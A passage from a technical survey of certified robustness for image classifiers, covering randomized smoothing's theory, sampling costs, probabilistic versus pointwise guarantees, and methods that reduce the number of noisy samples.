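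Verification times out far less often on networks trained for 8/255 than on those trained for 2/255. This is probably because training for a larger radius has to rely more on the interval loss, which leaves fewer unstable neurons but also lowers ordinary accuracy by more than 25 points.

Unequal verification can also distort comparisons between training methods, because a network looks more robust when it is certified with a stronger verifier. CTBench, a 2024 benchmark, retrained the main methods with comparable schedules and careful tuning, and certified all the networks in the same way. Almost every method did better than its original paper had reported, and much of the newer methods' apparent advantage over plain IBP and other early methods disappeared.

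## Randomized smoothing: paying in samples

Bound propagation has to follow every operation inside a network, whereas randomized smoothing only counts the labels the network assigns to noisy copies of the input. Smoothing therefore works with any classifier that returns a label, but the computation it needs grows with the number of copies.

### The smoothed classifier

Let $f$ be the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues define the smoothed classifier as

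$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ adds an independent, normally distributed random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value, and $g$ returns the class that $f$ would give most often under this noise. The user chooses one $\sigma$ in advance for all inputs.

This noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. With $\sigma=0.25$, its standard deviation is 64 brightness levels, and its L2 norm on a CIFAR-10 image is about 14, while the certified radii are below 1.

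Let $p$ be the probability that $f$ assigns a noisy copy to the top class. If $p$ is above 1/2, the prediction of $g$ cannot change within a radius of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of this function. With $\sigma=0.25$, a 90% vote gives a radius of 0.32 and a 99% vote gives 0.58. The usual radius of 36/255 needs a vote of about 71%.

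To see where the formula comes from, think of the noisy copies as a cloud around $x$. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the whole cloud, while the regions that $f$ assigns to each class stay where they are. Cohen and colleagues ask which arrangement of those regions would lose the most votes. Using the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing, they prove that the worst case is a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. The top class then keeps a share of

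$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and 90% of the vote for the top class, a perturbation of size 0.2 could cut that share to 68%, and one of size 0.32 could cut it to 50%.

When there are only two classes, no method that uses only the vote shares can certify a larger radius than this. With more classes, using the runner-up's share $p_B$ as well as the winner's share $p_A$ gives the radius $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, which is never smaller than the radius from $p_A$ alone. A particular network can still be robust beyond its certified radius. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version predicts the same class everywhere, although the certified radius at one input is arbitrarily close to zero.

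### A Lipschitz bound with an unknown score

Smoothing is also a Lipschitz method. Give each class the score $G_c(x)=\Phi^{-1}\big(P(f(x+\varepsilon)=c)\big)$. Two papers, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019), independently prove that this score has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, whatever the base classifier. The gap between two scores therefore changes by at most $2/\sigma$ per unit of perturbation. As Brau and colleagues show, dividing the margin by this constant gives the radius of Cohen and colleagues:

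$$\frac{G_A(x)-G_B(x)}{2/\sigma}=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

For votes of 90% and 10% with $\sigma=0.25$, the margin is 2.56 and the constant is $2/\sigma=8$, so the radius is again 0.32. The factor is 2 instead of the $\sqrt2$ in the earlier margin formula because $1/\sigma$ bounds how fast each score changes separately, and both can change at that rate at once.

A Lipschitz network computes its exact scores in one forward pass, but it is hard to make its Lipschitz constant small without ruining accuracy. The constant for a smoothed classifier is known before training, but its score depends on an average over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. No practical formula gives that average for a neural network, so the user has to estimate it by sampling.

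Randomized smoothing can be combined with a Lipschitz bound on the base network. The worst case above needs a base classifier that switches class abruptly at a flat boundary. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that if the base network's Lipschitz constant rules out such an abrupt change, the smoothed classifier has a smaller Lipschitz constant, so the same margin certifies a larger radius.

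### The certification algorithm

Cohen and colleagues certify an input as follows, with a failure probability $\alpha$ of 0.001:

1. Classify $n_0=100$ noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify $n=100{,}000$ fresh copies and count how many the base classifier assigns to the candidate.
3. From this count $k$, compute a lower bound $\underline p$ on the candidate's true probability.
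4. If $\underline p$ is above 1/2, return the candidate and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$. Otherwise abstain.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, the value of $\underline p$ at which a count of $k$ or more would have probability exactly $\alpha$. If the true probability were smaller, a count that high would be even less likely. The bound is therefore wrong with probability at most $\alpha$ for each input, however the base classifier behaves.

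The first sample is separate because picking the winner and measuring its share on the same votes would tend to overstate the share of a class that won by chance. A hundred copies are usually enough for the first sample, since one class tends to dominate. If the first step picks the wrong class, that class will rarely get a majority in the second sample, so the procedure usually abstains rather than issuing a false certificate.

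The algorithm also doesn't estimate the runner-up's share. It assumes the runner-up got every vote the candidate didn't, which Cohen and colleagues found is close to what usually happens.

### Why samples limit the radius

Suppose the base classifier gives the same answer for every possible input. The smoothed classifier is then robust at any radius, but a finite sample can't prove it. If the candidate's true probability were $p$, all $n$ copies would agree with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives the Clopper–Pearson bound for a unanimous vote:

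$$\underline p=\alpha^{1/n}, \qquad R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

The table gives this ceiling for $\alpha=0.001$, and the radius when exactly 90% of the copies agree.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound, unanimous vote | Largest certifiable radius | Radius with 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.76σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.11σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.23σ |
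| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 1.26σ |

Using a thousand times as many copies multiplies the largest certifiable radius by only about two and a half. The normal distribution's tails are so thin that each further increase in radius requires ruling out a much rarer event. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, all classified the same way, and 5σ takes 24 million.

The last column shows that large samples matter mostly for inputs with nearly unanimous votes. At 90% agreement, even an infinite sample would certify a radius of only 1.28σ, so going from 10,000 copies to 100,000 adds very little.

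A larger $\sigma$ raises the ceiling proportionally and takes no extra computation, but it obscures more of the image. The next table gives Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for networks trained at four noise levels, with ceilings calculated from the formula above.

| σ | Ceiling with 100,000 copies | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
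| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

Certified accuracy drops to zero above the ceiling. With $\sigma=0.25$, a quarter of the images are certified at radius 0.75 and none at 1.0, even though some may well be robust at that radius.

### What certification costs

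Cohen and colleagues measured a certification time of 110 seconds per image on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 1,528 GPU-hours, or about nine weeks on one card. A researcher comparing several noise levels has to repeat the computation for each one.

This is why so many papers certify only a small subset. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers typically test smoothing on 1% of the ImageNet validation set, or 500 images. For a certified accuracy of 49%, sampling that few images gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points either way, so a two-point difference between methods tested on separate subsets means little.

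Memory use depends on how many copies the software processes at once. An ImageNet copy at 224 by 224 takes 0.6 MB, so a batch of 1,000 takes 600 MB and all 100,000 would take 60 GB, before counting the network's activations. Larger batches reduce latency until the GPU is fully busy, after which reducing it further requires more GPUs.

### Predicting takes far fewer copies

A user who only wants the smoothed classifier's prediction doesn't need a precise estimate of the vote, so Cohen and colleagues use a separate procedure. It classifies $n$ noisy copies of the input, compares the counts of the two leading classes, and abstains unless the probability of a fair coin producing a split at least that uneven is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.001$ and only two classes receiving votes, the leading class needs at least 67 of 100 votes, or just under 52% of 10,000.

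On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$, this procedure gave the following results:

| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Using 100 copies instead of 10,000 cuts the time per prediction from about 15 seconds to 0.15. Accuracy drops by only four points, because most of the extra abstentions are on images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong anyway.

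Even so, classifying 100 copies takes 100 times as much computation as ordinary classification. The user can't just run the base classifier once instead, because the certificate doesn't apply to it.

Another weakness is that the certified radius doesn't rule out frequent abstention. An attacker who stays inside the radius can't change the smoothed classifier's top class, but may be able to bring the vote so close to an even split that the prediction procedure abstains most of the time. This could itself be a failure for a system that has to keep working under attack.

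### What the samples buy

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier. That classifier can be a transformer, which has no useful global Lipschitz constant, or a model that the user can only query for labels. Making the network larger increases the time needed to classify each noisy copy of the input but doesn't loosen the bound. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet.

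The base classifier has to recognize noisy images, and a network trained only on clean ones usually can't. Cohen and colleagues therefore add noise of the same $\sigma$ to the training images. This requires no special layers or bound computations, so a training step takes about as long as usual.

Cohen and colleagues also compared smoothing with the convex dual method of Wong and Kolter on the same small residual network. Smoothing certified more CIFAR-10 images at all but the smallest radii. They attribute this to the dual method's training, which restricts the network so heavily that many of its filters become zero. With a 110-layer base classifier, smoothing did better at every radius.

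High-resolution images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 image gives a 56-by-56 image with a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, so a network can still classify it at a $\sigma$ that would obscure a small image. The same L2 radius is a weaker guarantee for a larger image, though, because a change of that size spread over more pixels alters each one less.

### Putting a denoiser in front

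*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) removes the need to retrain the classifier. It places a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The theorem applies to the two networks together as the base classifier, so the certificate is unchanged.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise of many strengths. For each noisy copy, the method finds the diffusion step whose noise level matches $\sigma$, rescales the copy to suit that step, denoises it once, and classifies the result.

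Diffusion models normally generate images in hundreds of steps. Running all of them for every copy would multiply the computation, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that errors also accumulate from step to step. Carlini and colleagues found that a single step was more accurate than the full process, which adds sharp details that weren't in the original image. A deterministic sampler that runs the denoiser 35 times was more accurate than the single step, but it raised accuracy only from 71.6% to 73.1% with their stronger CIFAR-10 classifier at $\sigma=0.5$.

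On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, the diffusion method reached a certified accuracy of 71.1%, compared with 49% in the original smoothing study, 33% for the custom denoiser and 57% for the best earlier method. At a radius of 3, it certified only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the denoiser generates content from the wrong class when the noise is very strong.

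Part of the improvement came from better classifiers trained on more data. To separate this effect from the denoiser's, Carlini and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with networks trained only on CIFAR-10. After fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images, they reached 63.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 60.4% for the best earlier result without extra data. The denoiser therefore helps by itself, but the gain is much smaller than the one reported on ImageNet.

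Each copy now goes through two large networks, a denoiser and a classifier. For ImageNet, the denoiser had 552 million parameters and the classifier had 305 million. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies per image on a sample of 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10, their system processed 825 copies per second on an A100. At that rate, a certificate with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes, eight times as long as in the original study, even though the GPU is much faster. The full test set would take 337 GPU-hours instead of 42.

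This is still slow on more recent hardware. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports 14.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an RTX 4090 for the same kind of system with only 10,000 copies. The paper's own method uses a second smoothed model to choose $\sigma$ for each input. The guarantee holds only where $\sigma$ stays constant, so the method must certify that choice as well, which raises the time to 22.58 seconds.

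The extra time doesn't always improve the results. With an unmodified classifier, the adaptive method certified 41.3% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 19.9% at 1.0, while a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 certified 49.5% and 28.6%. The adaptive method could certify images beyond the fixed method's maximum radius of 1.6, but only 4.7% of images at a radius of 1.75.

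## Deterministic and probabilistic guarantees

A certificate from a Lipschitz margin or from bound propagation is a proof, derived from the network's weights and a particular input, that no perturbation inside the ball changes the prediction. A smoothing certificate is probabilistic because it depends on sampled noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over that noise, their procedure either abstains or returns a class and radius that are correct for the smoothed classifier. This guarantee does not cover the base classifier, whose prediction may change well inside the certified radius.

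### What alpha measures

Before the procedure is run on an input where the smoothed classifier is not robust at radius $r$, the probability that it will falsely certify that input at $r$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.001$, running the procedure on 10,000 inputs therefore produces at most ten false certificates on average. If the error rate were exactly 0.001 on every input, the probability of at least one false certificate would be 99.995%, so this setting does not justify claiming that all 10,000 certificates are correct.

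$\alpha$ bounds the probability that the procedure issues a false certificate for a given input, not the share of issued certificates that are false. Suppose $\alpha = 0.001$ and all 10,000 inputs fall just short of being robust at $r$. The procedure might then certify ten of them, and all ten certificates would be false.

Ten is a worst case, though, and the false certificates tend to overstate the radius only slightly. For an input whose true vote is 90%, the smoothing formula gives a radius of 1.28σ. To make the reported radius too large by even 0.05σ, the vote in a sample of 100,000 copies would have to be about 12 standard errors above its average, which practically never happens.

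### Making every certificate hold at once

The chance that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. So to make all 10,000 certificates hold at once with probability 99.9%, the user divides $\alpha = 0.001$ by 10,000 and certifies each input with a failure probability of $10^{-7}$. For a fixed number of samples $n$, this smaller $\alpha$ reduces the largest certifiable radius, which is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$ when the vote is unanimous.

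| Certificates that must all hold | α per input | Largest radius, 100,000 copies | Copies needed to keep 3.81σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $10^{-3}$ | 3.81σ | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-7}$ | 3.60σ | 233,000 |
| A year of video at 30 frames per second | about $10^{-12}$ | 3.45σ | about 400,000 |

An input with a 90% vote loses even less. Its radius goes from 1.26σ to 1.25σ when $\alpha$ falls from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-7}$.

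Increasing the radius takes many more copies than increasing the confidence. The probability of a misleading unanimous vote, $p^n$, shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows, so at a radius of 3.81σ, every additional 33,000 copies or so cut $\alpha$ by a factor of ten. Increasing the radius from 3.81σ to 5σ while keeping $\alpha$ at 0.001 takes about 240 times as many copies.

Papers on Lipschitz networks often emphasize the extra computation that randomized smoothing needs for higher confidence. Hu and colleagues, who built LipNeXt, write that lowering the false positive rate requires significantly more noisy images, and Brau and colleagues also list this extra computation as a drawback of smoothing. Higher confidence does require more noisy copies to certify the same radius, but at most useful radii, reducing $\alpha$ by a factor of ten thousand requires only 2.3 times as many. Alternatively,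 the number of copies can stay the same if a slightly smaller radius is acceptable. When Cohen and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on ImageNet, certified accuracy hardly changed.

A researcher who only wants to report certified accuracy doesn't need every certificate to be right, because a few false ones barely change the total. If the procedure certifies a share $\hat a$ of $m$ test inputs with the correct label, Cohen and colleagues prove that the true certified accuracy is at least

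$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\hat a-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\rho)}{m}}-\frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{3m}\right)$$

except with probability $\rho$. With $\alpha$ and $\rho$ both at 0.001, a measured 61% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images becomes 60.8%, and 49% on a sample of 500 ImageNet images becomes 48.0%. They considered the difference negligible and left the correction out of their main results.

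### Repeated queries

A deployed smoothing system also has to sample its predictions, and it may abstain. On an attacked input, the certificate might be false, or the sampled prediction might differ from the smoothed classifier's true prediction, each with probability at most $\alpha$. Two runs on the same input can therefore disagree, which never happens with a deterministic method on the same hardware and software.

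An attacker can exploit a randomized classifier by submitting the same input repeatedly. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who pester their parents until the parents give in. If the classifier gets an input right with probability $p$, it gets it right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. At 99% per attempt, the chance of getting all 100 of 100 attempts right is 37%.

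To measure the effect, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, split the results into groups and took the majority class in each group as one prediction. As the number of attempts rose, the randomized classifier's accuracy fell below that of a version that reused the same noise for every query, even with 100 copies per prediction.

Those were plain majority votes. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains when the vote is close, which limits the probability of a wrong answer to $\alpha$ per query. Over 1,000 queries at $\alpha=0.001$, the bound on the chance of at least one wrong answer grows to 63%, but the actual chance can approach that only when the inputs are near a tie. If the true split between two classes is 60 to 40, the chance that the minority class gets the required 67 of 100 votes is less than one in ten million.

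The attacker could also resubmit a fragile input until the system certifies it. At $\alpha=0.001$ this takes at least 1,000 attempts on average. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and at that speed 1,000 attempts take about four hours of GPU time. At $\alpha=10^{-7}$ the attacker needs at least ten million attempts on average, which take almost five years. An operator can therefore handle persistent attackers in the same way as large test sets, by dividing $\alpha$ by the number of queries the system will accept.

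### Noise that nobody can predict

A defence can counter nagging by using the same noise every time. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness in defences where possible. In their tests, fixed-noise and random versions were equally robust to projected gradient descent attacks when the defence used about five or more noisy copies, so they attribute the robustness to averaging over many copies rather than to randomness.

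Their finding concerns resistance to known attacks, which is not enough for a certificate. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the noise is a random sample drawn independently of the input. An attacker who knows the exact 100,000 noise vectors can search for an input on which they give a misleading vote, and $\alpha$ then no longer bounds the probability of a false certificate. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore assume that the system draws fresh noise for every query and that the attacker doesn't know it when choosing the perturbation. A system could compute its noise from the input and a secret key, so that identical inputs always get identical answers. But an attacker could still get new noise, and so another attempt, by changing one pixel by one level.

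The noise also has to have the right distribution. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) attacked the random number generator instead of the image. Replacing the normal distribution with another distorted the certificates but was fairly easy to detect. They then altered one bit in every 64 inside PCG64, the default generator of the widely used NumPy library. This made the robustness estimates too high or too low by a factor of up to 81, and the randomness tests from NIST, the US standards agency, did not detect the change at their default settings.

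Someone with that much access to a Lipschitz system could change its stored constant, but the operator can check the constant by recomputing it from the weights. Subtly wrong noise is harder to detect because it looks like correct noise.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

The guarantee of Cohen and colleagues is probabilistic but still pointwise, meaning that the bound $\alpha$ applies to each input separately, however unusual. Some faster methods offer a marginal guarantee, which limits the average error rate over inputs from some distribution. The method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, for example, limits how often the system approves a prediction that an attacker has flipped. They state that this limit is not guaranteed to hold for any particular input, class or subpopulation.

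Suppose a system reads road signs, and 200 of every 10,000 images show night scenes. A marginal guarantee of 1% allows 100 false certificates per 10,000 images. If all 100 were for night images, the system would wrongly certify half of the night images and still meet its guarantee. With a pointwise failure probability of 1%, the expected number of false certificates among the 200 night images would be at most two.

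The operator could calibrate the method separately on night scenes, but this takes data. These methods set a threshold using a calibration set, a sample of inputs held back from training. The standard calculation counts the future input as one more possible error, so even with no errors on $n$ calibration inputs, it can't guarantee an error rate below $1/(n+1)$. A guarantee of 1% needs at least 99 night images, which means collecting about 5,000 ordinary ones. A guarantee of $10^{-7}$ needs ten million calibration inputs. The data requirement grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, rather than to its logarithm as in pointwise smoothing.

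A marginal guarantee also depends on future inputs resembling the calibration set, and attacked inputs may not, because the attacker chooses them. Zargarbashi and colleagues require only the original, unaltered input to come from the calibration distribution, and their bound covers every allowed perturbation of it. The guarantee in *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) applies to a test input that itself comes from that distribution. It shows that the smoothed classifier is stable around a clean image, but the deployed system answers with a different network trained to imitate the smoothed classifier. If an attacker submits an altered image, the calibration doesn't cover that network's answer.

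Certified accuracy is also an average, even when every individual certificate is proven. A network certified on 60% of a test set might be certified on almost none of its night scenes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), a paper on training networks for deterministic certification, acknowledges that high certified accuracy does not generally guarantee robustness to other types of perturbation or on inputs far from the training distribution. An operator with pointwise certificates notices the problem because the system keeps failing to certify night scenes, whereas an operator with only a marginal guarantee cannot tell a false approval from a correct one.

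### Is a small error good enough?

Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical applications, even with a false positive rate below 0.1%, because these applications need absolute guarantees. Lowering $\alpha$ to $10^{-12}$ doesn't meet this requirement, since no finite sample can bring $\alpha$ to zero.

The usual answer is that nothing else in a deployed system has an error rate of zero either. Cryptography has faced the same question. Programs that generate encryption keys often check whether a number is prime with a randomized test, which accepts a non-prime with probability at most $4^{-k}$ after $k$ rounds. *Too good to be true* (2016) adds the probability $p_f$ that a hardware fault causes a false acceptance, which gives

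$$4^{-k}(1-p_f)+p_f.$$

More rounds shrink the first term, but the total never falls below $p_f$. According to the paper, $p_f$ is far above the $2^{-128}$ that an analysis of the algorithm alone gives.

A deterministic certificate also has such a floor. Its theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but the computer that applies it rounds numbers and runs software with bugs. In the 2026 verification competition, even the winning tool gave an incorrect answer, and the published code for the ECO layer produced layers whose norms were not 1. Such errors can be worse than sampling errors because running the same code again reproduces them, whereas a second run with fresh noise will usually expose a smoothing certificate that was wrong by chance. A wrong Lipschitz constant can also invalidate the certificates for every input.

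But smoothing runs on the same computers and its code can have bugs too, so it has all of these risks plus $\alpha$. The argument therefore shows only that $\alpha=10^{-7}$ adds very little to the risks both kinds of certificate already have, not that smoothing is safer.

How robust a network will be in use is also much more uncertain. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) finds that certified robustness varies far more than accuracy between networks that differ only in their random training seed. The variation exceeds most of the improvements reported in papers on certified training, and networks that did better than average on one test set did not always do so on another. This uncertainty is about how many future inputs a network will certify, not whether a given certificate is true, so it doesn't reassure someone who needs every issued certificate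 to hold.

The possibility of error seems a weak reason to reject smoothing, as long as the operator sets $\alpha$ according to the number of queries. The need for trustworthy, unpredictable noise and the amount of computation are stronger objections. Marginal guarantees are harder to defend on the same grounds, because their errors can concentrate on the inputs that matter most.

### Certified robustness and security

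Cullen and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that certified robustness does not yet imply security, an objection that applies equally to deterministic certificates. One reason they give is that a certificate cannot show whether an input is clean or attacked, which they call the "paradox of detection without distinction". They also criticize the lack of clear criteria practitioners could use to judge certification schemes.

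This distinction is unnecessary in the deployment that Zargarbashi and colleagues describe. If the attacker stayed within the radius, a certificate for the received input also covers the original, so the attack can't have changed the prediction. For images, the same ball can be used around either input, but this may not hold for text. If the attacker can insert words, the original is the received text with some words deleted, so the system has to certify against deletions.

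This answers the paradox only for attackers who stay within the certified radius, and they don't have to. Even a change that a person probably wouldn't notice can exceed the usual CIFAR-10 radius. Cullen and colleagues are therefore right that a certificate alone doesn't make a system secure. It rules out attacks within the radius, and how much that helps depends on whether real attackers have a reason to stay within it.

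Some later work measures certification on attacked inputs directly. *MRCert* (2026) deals with patch attacks, in which the attacker may change a small region of the image in any way. It reports certification results for clean and attacked images separately, and the two can differ. A competing method, PC, achieved higher certified accuracy than *MRCert* on clean images, but *MRCert* shows that PC cannot certify attacked images at all.

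## Reducing the number of samples that smoothing needs

The standard smoothing procedure classifies 100,000 noisy copies of every image, even when the first hundred results leave little doubt about the answer. Some methods skip the unnecessary copies and still guarantee each certificate separately. Others replace most of the sampling with a trained network or a formula, which can save far more computation but weakens the guarantee.

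### Stopping as soon as the votes allow it

Some systems only have to decide whether they can certify an image at one required radius. It isn't valid for such a system to compute the Clopper–Pearson bound after every batch of copies and stop once the bound is high enough, because every check is another chance for a misleading count. With ten checks, the probability of a false certificate can be up to ten times $\alpha$.

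Voracek's 2024 paper, *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, avoids this problem with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size at once. One way to build them is to treat the votes as a series of bets. With $\sigma=0.25$ and a required radius of 36/255, the top class needs more than 71.4% of the vote. A test for this works as follows:

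1. Start with a stake of 1 and guess the class's true share, say 90%.
2. Classify one noisy copy. If it votes for the class, multiply the stake by 0.9/0.714, or 1.26. If not, multiply it by 0.1/0.286, or 0.35.
3. Certify the image if the stake has reached $1/\alpha$, which is 1,000 for $\alpha=0.001$.
4. Otherwise go back to step 2, and abstain if the number of copies reaches a set limit.

If the true share is exactly 71.4%, the stake stays the same on average, and if the share is lower, it shrinks on average. By Ville's inequality, such a stake has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. The system can therefore check the stake after every copy. A bad guess only slows the test, and the system can revise the guess between copies.

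With a good guess, the test takes about 25 copies on average if the true share is 99%, 70 if it is 90%, and 2,100 if it is 75%. To get a radius instead of a yes-or-no answer, the system tests every possible share at once and uses the highest one it has ruled out.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for Voracek's betting method on an A100. On CIFAR-10, the method took 1.2 seconds per image, while standard smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies took 9.8 seconds. On ImageNet, it took 24.9 seconds, while standard smoothing took 123.5. Its certified accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of the standard procedure's at every radius tested.

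### Choosing the sample size for each image

Another approach uses a small pilot sample to decide how many copies an image needs. Chen and colleagues proposed a version in 2022, and Seferis and colleagues another in 2024. The guarantee still holds for each input as long as the final count uses only copies drawn after the system has fixed the sample size.

Park and colleagues implemented a method of this kind and an early-stopping method, both with a limit of 10,000 copies per image. The user sets a tolerance, which is how much smaller the certified radius may be than with full sampling. The table gives the average number of copies per image for tolerances of 1% and 5%.

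| Dataset | Pilot sample, 1% | Pilot sample, 5% | Early stopping, 1% | Early stopping, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 6,378 | 2,171 | 6,429 | 1,514 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,883 | 2,373 | 7,281 | 2,758 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,579 | 2,358 | 7,414 | 3,038 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5,548 | 2,355 | 7,499 | 3,159 |

Their early-stopping method applies an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound to whatever count it has when it stops, so its true failure probability can exceed the stated one. Dividing $\alpha$ by the number of checks would fix this and change the radii only slightly.

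The savings depend on the implementation. When Lin and colleagues timed the method of Chen and colleagues, it was only 1.5 times as fast as standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 times as fast on ImageNet. It also lost about two points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and three to five on ImageNet.

### Using information the standard procedure ignores

*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare et al., 2024) reuses a network's certificates to certify a modified version of it, such as a compressed one. If the old network gives a class at least 90% of the vote and the new one disagrees with it on at most 0.7% of noisy copies, the new network must give that class at least 89.3%. Agreement on all of 1,000 sampled copies establishes the 0.7% limit at $\alpha=0.001$. The new radius is then 1.24σ, while certifying from scratch with 1,000 copies and a 90% vote gives 1.11σ. The failure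 probabilities of the old certificate and the disagreement limit add up, and the method only helps with inputs already certified for the old network, such as a fixed test set.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, by Delattre and colleagues, proposes less conservative confidence intervals, which give a larger radius from the same votes. If the true vote shares are 60% for the winner and 20% for the runner-up, the standard practice of assigning all the remaining votes to the runner-up reduces the radius from 0.55σ to 0.25σ. But the runner-up's share is also unknown, so the procedure has to bound several shares at once while keeping the total probability of error within $\alpha$.

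All these methods keep the guarantee pointwise, because they certify each input using noise drawn around that input. If the system starts receiving different kinds of images, the number of noisy copies it needs and how often it abstains may change, but the shift can't invalidate a certificate.

### Smoothing only part of the network

*SPLITZ* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) combines smoothing with a Lipschitz bound. It splits the network in two, runs the first part once on the clean image, then uses the second part to classify many noisy copies of the first part's output.

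Suppose sampling shows that the second part's majority vote is stable up to a distance $R$. If the first part's Lipschitz constant is $L$, a perturbation of the image has to be larger than $R/L$ before it can move the intermediate output further than $R$. Zhong and Tandon use a local constant $L_\gamma$, which holds only within a distance $\gamma$ of the image, so the certified radius is

$$r=\max_{\gamma\ge 0}\;\min\left(\frac{R}{L_\gamma},\;\gamma\right).$$

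For example, if $R=0.5$ and the local constant is 0.8 everywhere within 0.7 of the image, the certified radius is 0.625. Training adds a penalty that keeps this constant small, usually below 1.

Splitting the network only slightly reduces the computation for each copy. Zhong and Tandon found that splitting after the first layer was enough on CIFAR-10, and in a 110-layer network this saves at most about 1% of each pass. The system also has to compute a local Lipschitz bound for every image. A later split would save more but would require a tight bound on a deeper part of the network.

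The main benefit of SPLITZ is higher certified accuracy for a given number of samples. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0, it reached 43.2%, compared with 22.0% for the original smoothing method and 39.8% for the best earlier one. On ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, it reached 38.6%, slightly below the best earlier method's 39.8%.

A small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee this improvement. If the first part only multiplied the image by 0.8, the same noise would obscure more of the shrunken image, which would cancel the gain from dividing by 0.8. The first part has to learn to suppress perturbations while preserving the differences between classes.

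The certificate is also pointwise, and it survives a change in the input distribution.

### Training a network to predict the vote

RRISE, the method of Park and colleagues, moves the sampling to before deployment:

1. Classify 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and record each class's share of the vote.
2. Copy the base classifier and retrain its last layer to predict these shares from the clean image. The result is called the surrogate.
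3. On separate calibration images, compare the surrogate's prediction for its top class with a lower bound found by sampling.
4. Choose an offset $\delta$ large enough to correct the surrogate's overestimates on all but a chosen share of these images.

For each new image, the surrogate predicts the top class's share of the vote, $q$, in one forward pass, and the certified radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q-\delta)$. If $q-\delta$ is above 1/2 and the bound holds, the surrogate's class has more than half the vote and must be the smoothed classifier's prediction, so the system doesn't need sampling to find the label either.

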